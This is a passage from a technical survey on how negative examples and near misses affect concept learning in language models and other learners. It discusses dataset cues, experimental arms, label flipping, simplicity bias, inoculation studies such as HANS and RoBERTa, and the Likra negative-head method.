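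For longer texts, the designer can count how often each word appears under each label. Proebsting and Poliak listed the words for which at least 80% of occurrences had the same label. Words that the concept depends on will appear on such a list, since every positive example of "red and square" is red. The designer should balance only the words that the concept doesn't depend on.

### Relabel the negatives independently

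Some edits meant to turn a positive example into a negative produce another positive, as with FLaRe's strings. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of the caption "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", which could still be true after replacing "child" with "girl". Auto-Comp's recipe, taken literally, makes "a blue sphere and a red cube" a negative for "a red cube and a blue sphere", although the two captions mean the same thing.

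A wrong label can remove the right rule, as it did for Mitchell's algorithm. For example, if the concept is "red and square" and the designer accidentally changes the size of a red square but still labels the result "no", the label is wrong because the result is still red and square.

| Example shown | Label | Conjunctions left |
|---|---|---|
| Large red square | yes | Eight, including "red and square" |
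| Small red square | no (wrong) | "large", "large and red", "large and square", "large red square" |
| Large red circle | no | "large and square", "large red square" |
| Large blue square | no | "large red square" |

The four objects leave only "red and square" as a possible rule when they are labelled correctly. If one label is wrong, a learner that uses every negative perfectly infers "large red square", and the examiner marks that answer wrong.

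Someone who hasn't seen the intended labels should relabel the items, or at least a sample of them, to catch these errors. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 sentence pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of the labels for GPT-4 but only 77.0% for PaLM 2, so they excluded PaLM 2's pairs from their later analysis.

Wrong examples don't affect all language models in the same way. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten input-output pairs from a hidden function, some with wrong outputs, and asked them to write the function as a program. They told the models that some examples might be wrong. These tasks have no separate negatives, but a wrong output can rule out the right function just as a mislabelled negative can. The table shows how often the program was right on all ten test inputs.

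| Model and task | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, operations on lists | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, letter-shift cipher | 68.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, letter-shift cipher | 50.0% | 24.3% | 15.3% | 11.0% |

On the cipher, one wrong example in ten halved DeepSeek-V3's score, while GPT-4o's rose. Average accuracy can also stay the same while results on individual tasks change. In one case, 30% of the tasks switched between solved and unsolved with no change in accuracy, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Much stronger models have since replaced DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and they may handle wrong examples better.

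### The limits of partial-input checks

A dataset can pass these checks and still contain a cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding code words to SNLI. When the premise was marked A, a hypothesis marked B followed from it, one marked F contradicted it, and one marked D did neither. They chose the other pairs of code words so that each word appeared equally often with every label. A single code word therefore gave no information about the label, but a classifier that saw both sentences could determine the label from the two code words.

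Feng and colleagues also found a cue of this kind in the original SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, cutting errors by about 15%.

Success on partial input does not always mean that the items are faulty. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models only the answer options from school science questions, and GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time. The written reasoning of three other models suggests that they often tried to infer the missing question. The inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model's answer was correct, and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Other successes came from weak items. In one, the right answer was a car engine and the other options were all kitchen items. When the researchers replaced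 the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer from the options alone.

Even when a cue is present, a particular model may not use it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark in which a judge model had to find an error inserted into one step of each record of an AI agent playing a text game. In 310 of 311 records, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning was almost always correct.

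Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but left the error in place. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored almost 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on those labels, lost 4 and 9 points. A classifier that couldn't see where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points, so the added text may explain these small losses. Only the trained judges depended on the cue, although it was available to every judge.

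## Measuring whether the learner used the negatives

A learner may not use the negatives even when they carry no cue of their own. For example, a learner that never considered the rule "red" will reject a red circle anyway. To test whether the negatives had any effect, the examiner has to change them, keep the rest of the problem fixed, and count how often the learner gives the shortcut's answer in each version.

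### Four versions of each problem

The experiment needs four versions, or arms, of every problem. Suppose again that the concept is "red and square" and the shortcut is "red".

| Arm | Examples shown | What a comparison with the near-miss arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positives only | Four red squares | The total effect of the near misses |
| Far negatives | Two red squares and two blue circles labelled "no" | Whether closeness matters |
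| Near misses | Two red squares and two red circles labelled "no" | |
| Unlabelled near misses | Two red squares and the same two red circles without labels | Whether the labels matter |

The experiment includes the unlabelled arm because a red circle can affect the learner even without a label. The learner can see from it that red things vary in shape, and may guess that shape matters. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers given a few labelled points and many unlabelled ones predict better by using the unlabelled ones.

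Every arm has four examples, so prompt length can't explain a difference between arms. But if the learner treats the examples as random draws from the concept, the two extra positives in the positives-only arm favour "red and square" over "red" by a further factor of about four, by the size principle. The examiner can check for this effect by rerunning that arm with only two positives.

Swapping a positive for a negative also removes whatever the positive would have taught. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples with each question. When they replaced one example with a question the model had got wrong, accuracy stayed the same on three of seven datasets and fell on four. These negatives are failed answers rather than items outside a concept, but the same problem applies. Without a run that has only one worked example,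 we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the failed answer was added or because the good example was removed.

All four prompts should state that the answer can be yes or no, since a learner that has seen only "yes" might otherwise never answer "no". Each problem needs a probe item, such as a new red circle, and a new positive example. The positive example detects a learner that avoids the shortcut's answer only by saying "no" to everything.

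### An invented result

The figures here are invented. An examiner runs 100 problems in each arm and counts the probes on which the learner gives the shortcut's answer.

| Arm | Shortcut answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Positives only | 60 |
| Far negatives | 55 |
| Unlabelled near misses | 50 |
| Near misses | 20 |

The near misses reduce shortcut answers by 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. Far negatives reduce them by only 5 points, so the other 35 depend on the negatives being close. Removing the labels from the near misses leaves a reduction of only 10 points, so the labels account for the other 30. If we treat the arms as separate samples, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points for the 40-point effect and about 14 points for the 5-point effect, so the effect of far negatives could be zero.

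The 40-point difference is an average over all problems, including those where the learner had no shortcut to give up. Suppose the learner gives a shortcut answer to 60 problems in the positives-only arm and still gives one to 15 of those 60 in the near-miss arm. It has then dropped the shortcut in 45 of the 60, or 75%. The other 5 shortcut answers in the near-miss arm come from problems where it avoided the shortcut in the positives-only arm.

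This 75% is too high if the learner's answers vary from run to run, because the learner gave some of the 60 shortcut answers only by chance. The examiner can correct for this by running the positives-only arm a second time. If the learner gives a shortcut answer again on 51 of the same 60 problems, the near misses removed the shortcut in (51 − 15) ÷ 60 = 60% of the problems.

### Rejecting a rule or storing an exception

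A learner can stop giving the shortcut's answer on items like the negatives but keep using the shortcut everywhere else. For example, after seeing a small red circle labelled "no", it might change its rule from "red" to "red, unless it's a small circle". Testing it on another small red circle would not reveal that it still uses the shortcut for other items.

The probe should break the shortcut in the same way as the negative but otherwise look different. A large, striped red circle in another part of the picture would work. A red triangle would be a worse choice, because a learner that accepts it may have adopted "red and not a circle", which is wrong but is still a general rule that fits every label, not a stored exception. If shortcut answers fell to 20 in 100 on probes that resemble the negatives but stayed at 55 in 100 on probes that look different, the learner would mostly have stored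 exceptions.

There is some evidence that transformers can use negative examples to reject shortcut rules. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) compares learners that apply a rule with learners that judge a new item by its similarity to stored examples across all features. Suppose a similarity-based learner has seen a large red square labelled "yes" and a small red circle labelled "no". It has no clear answer for a large red circle, which shares two of its three features with each example, but the rule "red and square" rejects it.

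In these experiments, small transformers trained on artificial data generalised by rule when they used information stored in their weights, but by similarity when they used examples in the prompt. Training them on sequences that required rules made them generalise by rule from the prompt as well. Whether a current language model generalises from its prompt by rule or by similarity may therefore depend on its training, so the examiner has to test it.

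### The closest existing experiment

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) comes closest to running the four arms. Its benchmark is named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of an unknown word whose meaning can't be worked out from a single sighting. The generated pictures show animals with unusual combinations of shape, skin texture and markings, such as a horse with snake scales and leopard spots. The model sees one positive and up to five negatives, then classifies eight new pictures.

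Each problem comes in three versions with the same positive and the same new pictures. Only the negatives differ, and they determine whether the concept is the shape, the texture or the markings. For example, if the positive is a horse with scales and spots and the negative is a pig with the same scales and spots, the concept can't be the scales or the spots, so it must be the shape.

Ogata and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models with all the examples, with only the positive example, and with only the negative examples. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

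| Model | All examples | Positive only | Negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.1% | 56.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.9% | 55.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.7% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 51.1% | 52.0% | 47.1% |

Adding the negatives raised the scores of the first three models by 7 to 11 points. InternVL3.5-14B was near chance in every condition. The number of pictures differed between conditions, and no condition showed the extra pictures without labels, so part of the gain could come from seeing more animals.

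The commercial models were not tested in the positive-only condition, but we can infer from the design that they used the negatives. A learner that ignores the negatives must give the same eight answers in all three versions. Of the eight new pictures, two share only the positive's shape, two only its texture, two only its markings, and two share none of these.

Accepting a picture that shares one feature is right in one version, where it raises accuracy on positives by 50 percentage points. It is wrong in the other two, where it lowers accuracy on negatives by about 16.7 points each. The gain is larger than the total loss, so the best policy is to accept all six pictures that share a feature. In every version, this policy accepts both positives and rejects two of the six negatives, for a balanced accuracy of (100% + 33.3%) ÷ 2 = 66.7%.

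GPT-6.1 Terra scored 88.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 90.4%, far above that limit, so the negatives must have changed their answers. But these scores don't show that the labels mattered, because a model might have noticed which feature varied between the pictures and guessed that it defined the concept.

The prompts for these scores told the models that exactly one of the three features mattered. Without that information, GPT-6.1 Terra fell to 71.4% and Gemini 4 Argon to 74.8%. Some of this drop may be reasonable behaviour, because "a horse with snake scales" also fits the examples when the pig is the negative. This rule rejects all eight new pictures, since none shares two features with the positive. To interpret a failure, an examiner therefore has to make sure the learner knows which kinds of rule are allowed, or supply negatives that exclude the others.

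The benchmark also varies how close the negatives are to the positive. A close negative differs only in the feature that defines the concept, so it eliminates both rival features. A more distant negative differs in two features and eliminates only one rival, so the model needs two complementary negatives to eliminate both. Gemma 4 31B scored 71.1% with close negatives and 62.1% with distant ones, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.6% and 90.2%.

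Misreading the pictures doesn't fully explain the gap. When Ogata and colleagues replaced the pictures with correct written descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 95.4% with close negatives but only 71.7% with distant ones. It was much more reliable when one negative eliminated both rivals than when it had to combine two negatives that each eliminated one.

### What a stated rule adds

The examiner can also ask the learner to write down its rule. A written rule may reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to probe for, and a program or a person can check it against every example. When the probe answers are unclear, the written rule can also help show whether the learner stored an exception or formed a new general rule.

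But working out a rule and applying one are different abilities. When Ogata and colleagues gave the models the correct rule and a written description of each new item, 15 of the 16 open-weight models scored at least 97%. When the same models had to infer the rule from written descriptions of the examples, some barely beat chance. Gemma 4 12B scored 100% when given the rule and 55.3% when it had to find it. A model that has the rule can also answer wrongly because it misreads a picture. InternVL3.5-14B, when given the rule, scored 100% with written descriptions of the new items but 72.4% with pictures.

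A model's difficulty with a rule can shrink when the prompt states the rule in words. *Uncovering Implicit Bias in Large Language Models with Concept Learning Dataset* (Wang, 2025) tested concepts such as "more than half" and "less than half". OLMo-2 models learned the "more than" concepts from examples more accurately than the "less than" ones, but the gap was much smaller when the prompt stated the concept in plain English. A test that used only stated rules would have mostly missed this bias.

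Asking for a rule can also change how the model solves the problem. In one of Ogata and colleagues' methods, the model proposes up to five rules, checks each against every example picture with a separate yes-or-no question, keeps the best one, and applies it to the new picture. This method raised the scores of six open-weight models by 4 to 14 points over a plain prompt. Asking the same models to reason step by step in one response raised three scores and lowered the other three. A rule from the longer procedure is good evidence of what the model can do with negatives, but not of what it does when simply asked for an answer.

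### Gains that come without labels

Raghuraman and colleagues' work on Bongard puzzles shows most clearly why an unlabelled arm is needed. They encoded each picture as a list of numbers, called features. To make solvers consider a puzzle's pictures together, they standardized each feature over all the positives and negatives, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies.

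A made-up puzzle with two features shows why this helps. The concept is "reading the laptop". One feature is the size of the laptop in the picture, which is irrelevant. The other is 1 if the person is looking at the screen and 0 if not.

| Picture | Laptop size | Looking at screen | Distance from query before | Distance from query after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive A | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Positive B | 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
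| Negative C | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Negative D | 10 | 0 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Query | 4 | 1 | | |

The solver gives the query the label of the nearest picture. Before standardization, the nearest picture is Negative C, because its laptop is the same size as the query's, so the solver answers incorrectly. The standard deviation is about 3.2 for laptop size and 0.5 for looking at the screen. Dividing by these values shrinks the differences in laptop size and enlarges the differences in looking at the screen, so Positive A becomes the nearest picture and the solver answers correctly.

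This calculation needs the negatives. Both positives have a 1 for looking at the screen, so the positives alone would give that feature a standard deviation of zero. But the calculation doesn't use the labels, so hiding which pictures were negative wouldn't change the result. The solver uses the labels only afterwards, to classify the query.

Standardization raised the accuracy of three simple classifiers by 5 to 10 points on Bongard-LOGO, a set of puzzles made from drawn shapes, but by only 0.3 to 1.3 points on Bongard's original puzzles. On Bongard-HOI, which uses photographs, Raghuraman and colleagues also tried standardizing with averages from the whole training set, which contain no information about the particular puzzle being solved.

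| Classifier | No standardization | Training-set statistics | The puzzle's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 68.9% | 70.1% | 71.1% |
| Support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes | 69.6% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 65.9% | 69.4% |

For the support vector machine, the puzzle's own pictures added nothing beyond general rescaling. For nearest neighbours, they account for 3.5 of the 5.9 points gained. The main experiments have no positives-only version, so they don't separate the effect of the negatives from that of the other positives. Any gain from the puzzle's own pictures therefore shows that context matters, but it doesn't show that the solver used a negative example to reject a rule.

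### Changing the labels

The examiner can also keep the near misses and change only their labels. If the red circle is labeled "yes" instead of "no", "red" becomes the right rule, and a learner that uses the label should start accepting red circles. Most experiments of this kind use ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, rather than tasks with hidden rules.

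Krishna Kumar (2025) recounts the early results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggested that models learned little from how items were paired with labels. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that very large models could follow systematically flipped labels, while smaller ones could not.

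Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B against the true labels on some of the tasks, with no examples and with eight.

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
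| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

In Krishna Kumar's experiments, flipping the labels in the examples raised the model's agreement with the flipped answers on SST-2 from 9.6%, its error rate without examples, to 52.6%. The labels clearly affected the model, though it didn't fully adopt their new meaning. Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that examples cannot override what the labels mean to these models, partly because the "semantic override rate" was zero. That rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and no answer can match both.

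The QQP result shows the opposite problem. Accuracy rose by 31 points when every label was wrong and by 38 points when every label was right. Most of the 38-point gain must have come from something other than the correct pairing of items and labels, such as the format or the kind of question. An examiner who compared only "no examples" with "correct labels" would have credited the labels with all 38 points.

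Other recent results also depend on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn flipped labels in tasks that involve understanding a passage, including two models with just over a billion parameters. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two models that process audio received examples with shuffled labels. They still produced answers in the right format, and their recognition of emotions in speech hardly changed, but their transcription worsened noticeably.

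A model already knows what the labels in these tasks mean, and it can often do the tasks without examples. A hidden rule with an invented name avoids both problems. A learner has no prior idea of what a "bnik" is, so a failure to respond to the labels would be easier to interpret.

### Do models start from the simple rule?

A negative can only remove a shortcut that the learner would otherwise have used, so it matters whether language models prefer simple rules. The thesis *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025) tests models with made-up words such as "bnik". It extends *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024). In one example from a prompt, Alice has 13 of 17 plants, and this is labeled as not "bnik of the plants". After 20 such examples, the model has to label a new one.

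The thesis measures a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one and "between 5 and 10" has three. As complexity rose from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

These results show that complex concepts are harder to learn, but they don't show that the models answered with a simpler rule when they failed, because overall accuracy can't establish that without probe items. The thesis notes a related difficulty, that "more than 5" and "more than 5 but not 7" agree on almost every number, and leaves out complex concepts that are too similar to simple ones. It also has no positives-only arm, since every prompt has ten positives and ten negatives.

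Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested the preference more directly. They gave GPT-4 labeled strings of five to seven 0s and 1s. The simple rule copies the first digit, and the complex rule takes the majority of three digits. For instance, if the complex rule uses the second, fourth and fifth digits, both rules give 1 for 11010, but only the simple rule gives 1 for 10110.

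When the examples fitted both the simple rule and the complex rule, GPT-4 tended to follow the simple one on a new string where the rules gave different answers. When the examples contradicted the simple rule, GPT-4's answers agreed more with the complex rule. This is close to what a test of negatives needs, because it establishes that the model takes the shortcut and then measures whether contrary evidence changes its answers.

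However, the second half of the result has a flaw. As Deora and colleagues describe the prompts, the two rules disagree on every contradicting example and on the final string. Because there are only two labels, the rule "give the opposite of the first digit" then fits every example and gives the expected answer. GPT-4 may have switched to this simple rule without finding the majority rule. Mixing strings on which the rules agree with strings on which they disagree would have prevented this.

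Their experiments with small transformers suggest where a preference for simplicity can come from. They trained these networks on sequences of symbols in which the next symbol depends on either the last one or the last several. If a sequence has T symbols drawn from an alphabet of V, and each depends on the previous s, an ideal Bayesian learner scores the hypothesis approximately as

fit to the sequence − ½ × Vˢ(V − 1) × log T.

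With three symbols, the penalty multiplies log T by 3 when s = 1 and by 27 when s = 3. Both hypotheses fit a sequence of the simpler kind about equally well, so the simpler one is preferred. If the sequence really depends on the last three symbols, the complex hypothesis is eventually preferred, because its advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T. The trained networks behaved in roughly this way. But networks trained only on the complex kind of sequence showed no preference for the simple explanation, so the preference depended on the training data.

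An examiner therefore can't assume that a model starts with the shortcut. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) gives models only positives, and finds that a list of members raises the probability of other members more than that of non-members. Batzoglou's contrastive task includes the NO worlds in every arm. None of these studies runs all four arms, so no one has yet measured how often a labelled near miss makes a current language model abandon a shortcut it had adopted.

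## What training on negatives changes

When a network is trained on examples instead of being given them in a prompt, each example shifts its weights slightly, and the rule it learns depends on their combined effect. One red circle labelled "no" makes Mitchell's algorithm permanently discard the rule "red". A network can be trained on a hundred such circles and still keep that rule, because training penalises errors without ruling them out, and rare errors add little to the total penalty.

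### How weak the pressure is

Suppose we train a network on 10,000 of the coloured shapes. Half are red squares labelled "yes", 1% are red circles labelled "no", and 49% are blue shapes labelled "no". A network that answers "yes" to every red shape and "no" to every blue one is wrong only about the red circles, so it is 99% accurate.

Training usually minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives every answer a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If it uses colour alone, the best it can do is to give every red object a 50/51 chance of "yes" and every blue object no chance. Its loss is then

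−0.50 × ln(50/51) − 0.01 × ln(1/51) ≈ 0.049.

Learning "red" therefore removes 93% of the starting loss, so also learning about shape can remove only the remaining 7%. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of near misses. Red squares make up half the data in every case.

| Red circles in the data | Accuracy of "red" | Loss left after learning "red" | Share of the starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
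| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.007 | 1% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.049 | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.270 | 39% |

The gradient, which determines how far each weight moves, is correspondingly small. With this loss, each example pushes the network's score up or down with a strength equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). In the 1% case, a red circle pushes the score for red objects down with a strength of 0.98, and a red square pushes it up with a strength of 0.02. There are 50 squares for every circle, so the pushes cancel and the network doesn't change.

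The network can only improve by using shape. If we code each feature as +1 or −1, the average push on the weight for shape is 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 0.02. At the start of training, the push on the weight for colour was about 0.49, which is about 25 times as strong. If the network learns from batches of 16 examples, 85% of the batches have no red circle, so most updates don't contain the relevant evidence.

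A weak push can still succeed over many updates if the network can easily detect shape. The calculation leaves out ease of detection, which experiments show matters a great deal.

### Short rules and stored exceptions

Networks also tend to learn simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this bias as a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. The paper proves that such a learner can predict new data from the same source well and still have the wrong rule, even if it can express the right one.

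One example is a language model that writes out all the steps of a calculation in one long text. If the result of an inner step stays visible and happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy it. In experiments, models trained this way failed on texts only modestly longer than the training ones. Models that saw only the current subproblem had nothing to copy from and stayed accurate on much longer texts.

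A learner that must fit every label would drop "red" after one red circle, but a network can keep "red" and memorise the circles. We can estimate when memorising is shorter by counting bits. Suppose the right rule takes 100 bits more to write down than the shortcut. In a set of 10,000 items, listing one exception takes about 13 bits, listing eight takes 91 and listing nine takes 101. A learner that minimised the total length would store up to eight exceptions and switch to the right rule at the ninth.

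Real networks don't follow this accounting exactly, and large ones can memorise far more than eight items. Once a network has memorised the red circles, its training loss is close to zero, so further training does almost nothing to move it away from "red". The examiner can't detect this from the training loss, because a network that learned the right rule would also have a loss close to zero.

### Inoculating RoBERTa

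Adding a few counterexamples to training data that otherwise fits a shortcut is called inoculation. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used it to measure how many counterexamples a network needs. The study tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns from ordinary text before it is trained on a specific task. The researchers compared the public version with 12 smaller-scale versions they had trained on between a million and a billion words.

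In each task, the model learned to sort sentences into two classes, and two rules fitted the training sentences equally well. One was grammatical, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and the other was superficial, such as "the sentence contains the word 'the'". Warstadt and colleagues created 20 tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five superficial ones. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with sentences for which the two rules gave different labels, and labelled these by the grammatical rule.

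| Text read before the task | When the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not by 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (the public RoBERTa) | Already partway there with no counterexamples |

Most of the versions with little pretraining could detect the grammatical feature, because they learned the grammatical rule when only that rule fitted the labels. Warstadt and colleagues excluded the cases where they didn't. The remaining models still tended to use the other feature. More pretraining changed that tendency, so the same ten sentences could be enough for one model and useless for another.

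The preference also depended on the shortcut. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured a rule about capital letters. On a task that set this rule against irregular past-tense verbs, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples, while the versions trained on 100 million and a billion words needed 100.

We can't credit these results to negative examples alone, because the experiment always added both negative sentences that the shortcut wrongly accepted and positive sentences that it wrongly rejected.

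The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, which makes it less likely that the learner simply memorized exceptions. Warstadt and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, whose classifiers learned even random labels perfectly when the training and test data came from the same domain.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, an easy shortcut is to judge that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. The shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies it too.

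*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for this overlap shortcut in models trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of those pairs and the wrong answer for 261, which is 0.07% of the collection. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by keeping the shortcut and adding a rule about negation, which leaves only 128 pairs that the two rules don't explain.

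McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, half of which contradict the overlap rule or a narrower version of it. They tested four models, including BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. All four did well on ordinary MNLI test pairs, but they mostly scored below 10% on the HANS pairs that contradict these rules, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data and retrained the models. Most of them now did very well on HANS. The exception, a model that ignores word order, failed wherever the answer depended on word order, much as the linear predictors in COCOLogic-V2 failed on rules they couldn't represent. That model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT's hardly changed.

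To test whether the models had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on those. BERT did well on some, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences like the one about the judge and the actor, where the second sentence does follow. Without the added data, the models had almost always answered yes when yes was correct. The negatives had weakened one shortcut, but they still included many passives where the second sentence doesn't follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of answering no to every passive.

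McCoy and colleagues did not try smaller amounts, so 30,000 isn't an estimate of how many pairs BERT needed.

### What edited pairs leave untouched

Counterfactually augmented data uses the same kind of edits as contrast sets, but for training. Someone edits each item just enough to change its label, and the network trains on both the original and the edited version.

If we pair every red square with a red circle, half the training items contradict the rule "red", so training discourages that shortcut as strongly as it can. But colour never varies within these pairs, so a network trained only on them may accept blue squares. An edit gives evidence only about the feature it changes. BERT failed on passives for a similar reason, since the training data no longer contained the passives whose correct answer was yes. NegCLIP fits the same pattern, as it gained far more on captions edited like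 its training captions than on others.

Removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the network will find the concept. In a 2020 study summarised by Warstadt and colleagues, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick inoculated models on sequences of numbers. They found it fairly easy to move the models away from a shallow rule but harder to move them towards a deeper one.

These experiments used models that are very small by current standards. The RoBERTa results suggest that models with more pretraining need fewer counterexamples, and some evidence suggests that later models rely less on exploitable cues. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of 820 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 language models on it. The models showed no reliance on cues in the answer options when they could also see the question.

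*BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models are much more accurate on questions that they can also answer from the options alone. They may be using cues in the options, or those questions may be easier.

Neither study trains its models on counterexamples. A model that ignores a cue when prompted may still learn it from labels, as the trained judges in Xu and Gao's study did. Yang and colleagues' experiments also show that language models can still learn a shortcut when their training data permit one. But none of this work repeats the inoculation experiment on a current large model, so it leaves open whether ten counterexamples in 10,000 would be enough today.

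### A second head for wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret avoided the problem of rare negatives by training a separate set of weights on them. Their method, Likra, adds two small sets of trainable weights, called heads, to one pretrained language model. The positive head is trained on questions paired with correct answers to make those answers more probable, and the negative head is trained the same way on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, Likra scores each option by subtracting the negative head's log probability from the positive head's, then picks the option with the highest score.

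One training question is "Which substance is a compound?" The correct answer is table salt, and a plausible wrong answer is salt water. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Positive head | Negative head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Salt water | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The positive head alone would choose salt water. The negative head assigns salt water an even higher probability as a wrong answer, so subtracting its score changes the choice to table salt.

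Hamdan and Yuret tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the table.

| Model and test | Base model | Trained on correct answers | With the negative head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
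| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

The gain came early and suddenly. On ARC-Challenge, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points in only eight more updates, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The correct answers were almost unnecessary, since replacing the positive head with the untrained base model gave similar results.

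Training one head on correct answers made those answers more probable but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, or near misses. Training the negative head on wrong answers made wrong answers more probable and correct ones less probable, even though this training included no correct answers. Ordinary training on correct answers includes no near misses, while the negative head trains only on near misses, so each of its updates provides evidence about them.

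### Knowledge or style?

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model the science it needs for the test. They conclude that the base model must already have had that knowledge, and that the wrong answers taught it to tell what is true from what merely sounds plausible.

Another possible explanation is that wrong options share a style, which the negative head has learned to recognise. Likra would then give a lower score to any option written in that style, whatever the question.

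This is a serious possibility for HellaSwag because of how its options were made. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the correct endings from video captions and how-to articles, and used OpenAI's first GPT model to write the wrong ones. They trained BERT to tell the two kinds apart, replaced the wrong endings it caught most easily, and repeated the process. BERT's final accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 25% for chance. Like SugarCrepe's filter, this one missed cues that other models can detect. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model from 2025 on the endings without the text they continue, it picked the correct ending 87% of the time.

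In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check about 10,000 HellaSwag questions for faults. It found language errors in the correct ending for 24.1% of the questions and in at least one of the three wrong endings for 68.6%. Counting the three wrong endings together exaggerates the difference. If errors occur independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings have one. Implausible content is probably the stronger cue, since 85.1% of the questions had a wrong ending with an utterly implausible phrase, such as "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". For most of the models tested, removing the opening text left about 70% of the answers unchanged.

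A negative head could learn a lot from endings like these without learning anything about common sense, so Likra's 96.3% on HellaSwag is weak evidence for Hamdan and Yuret's explanation.

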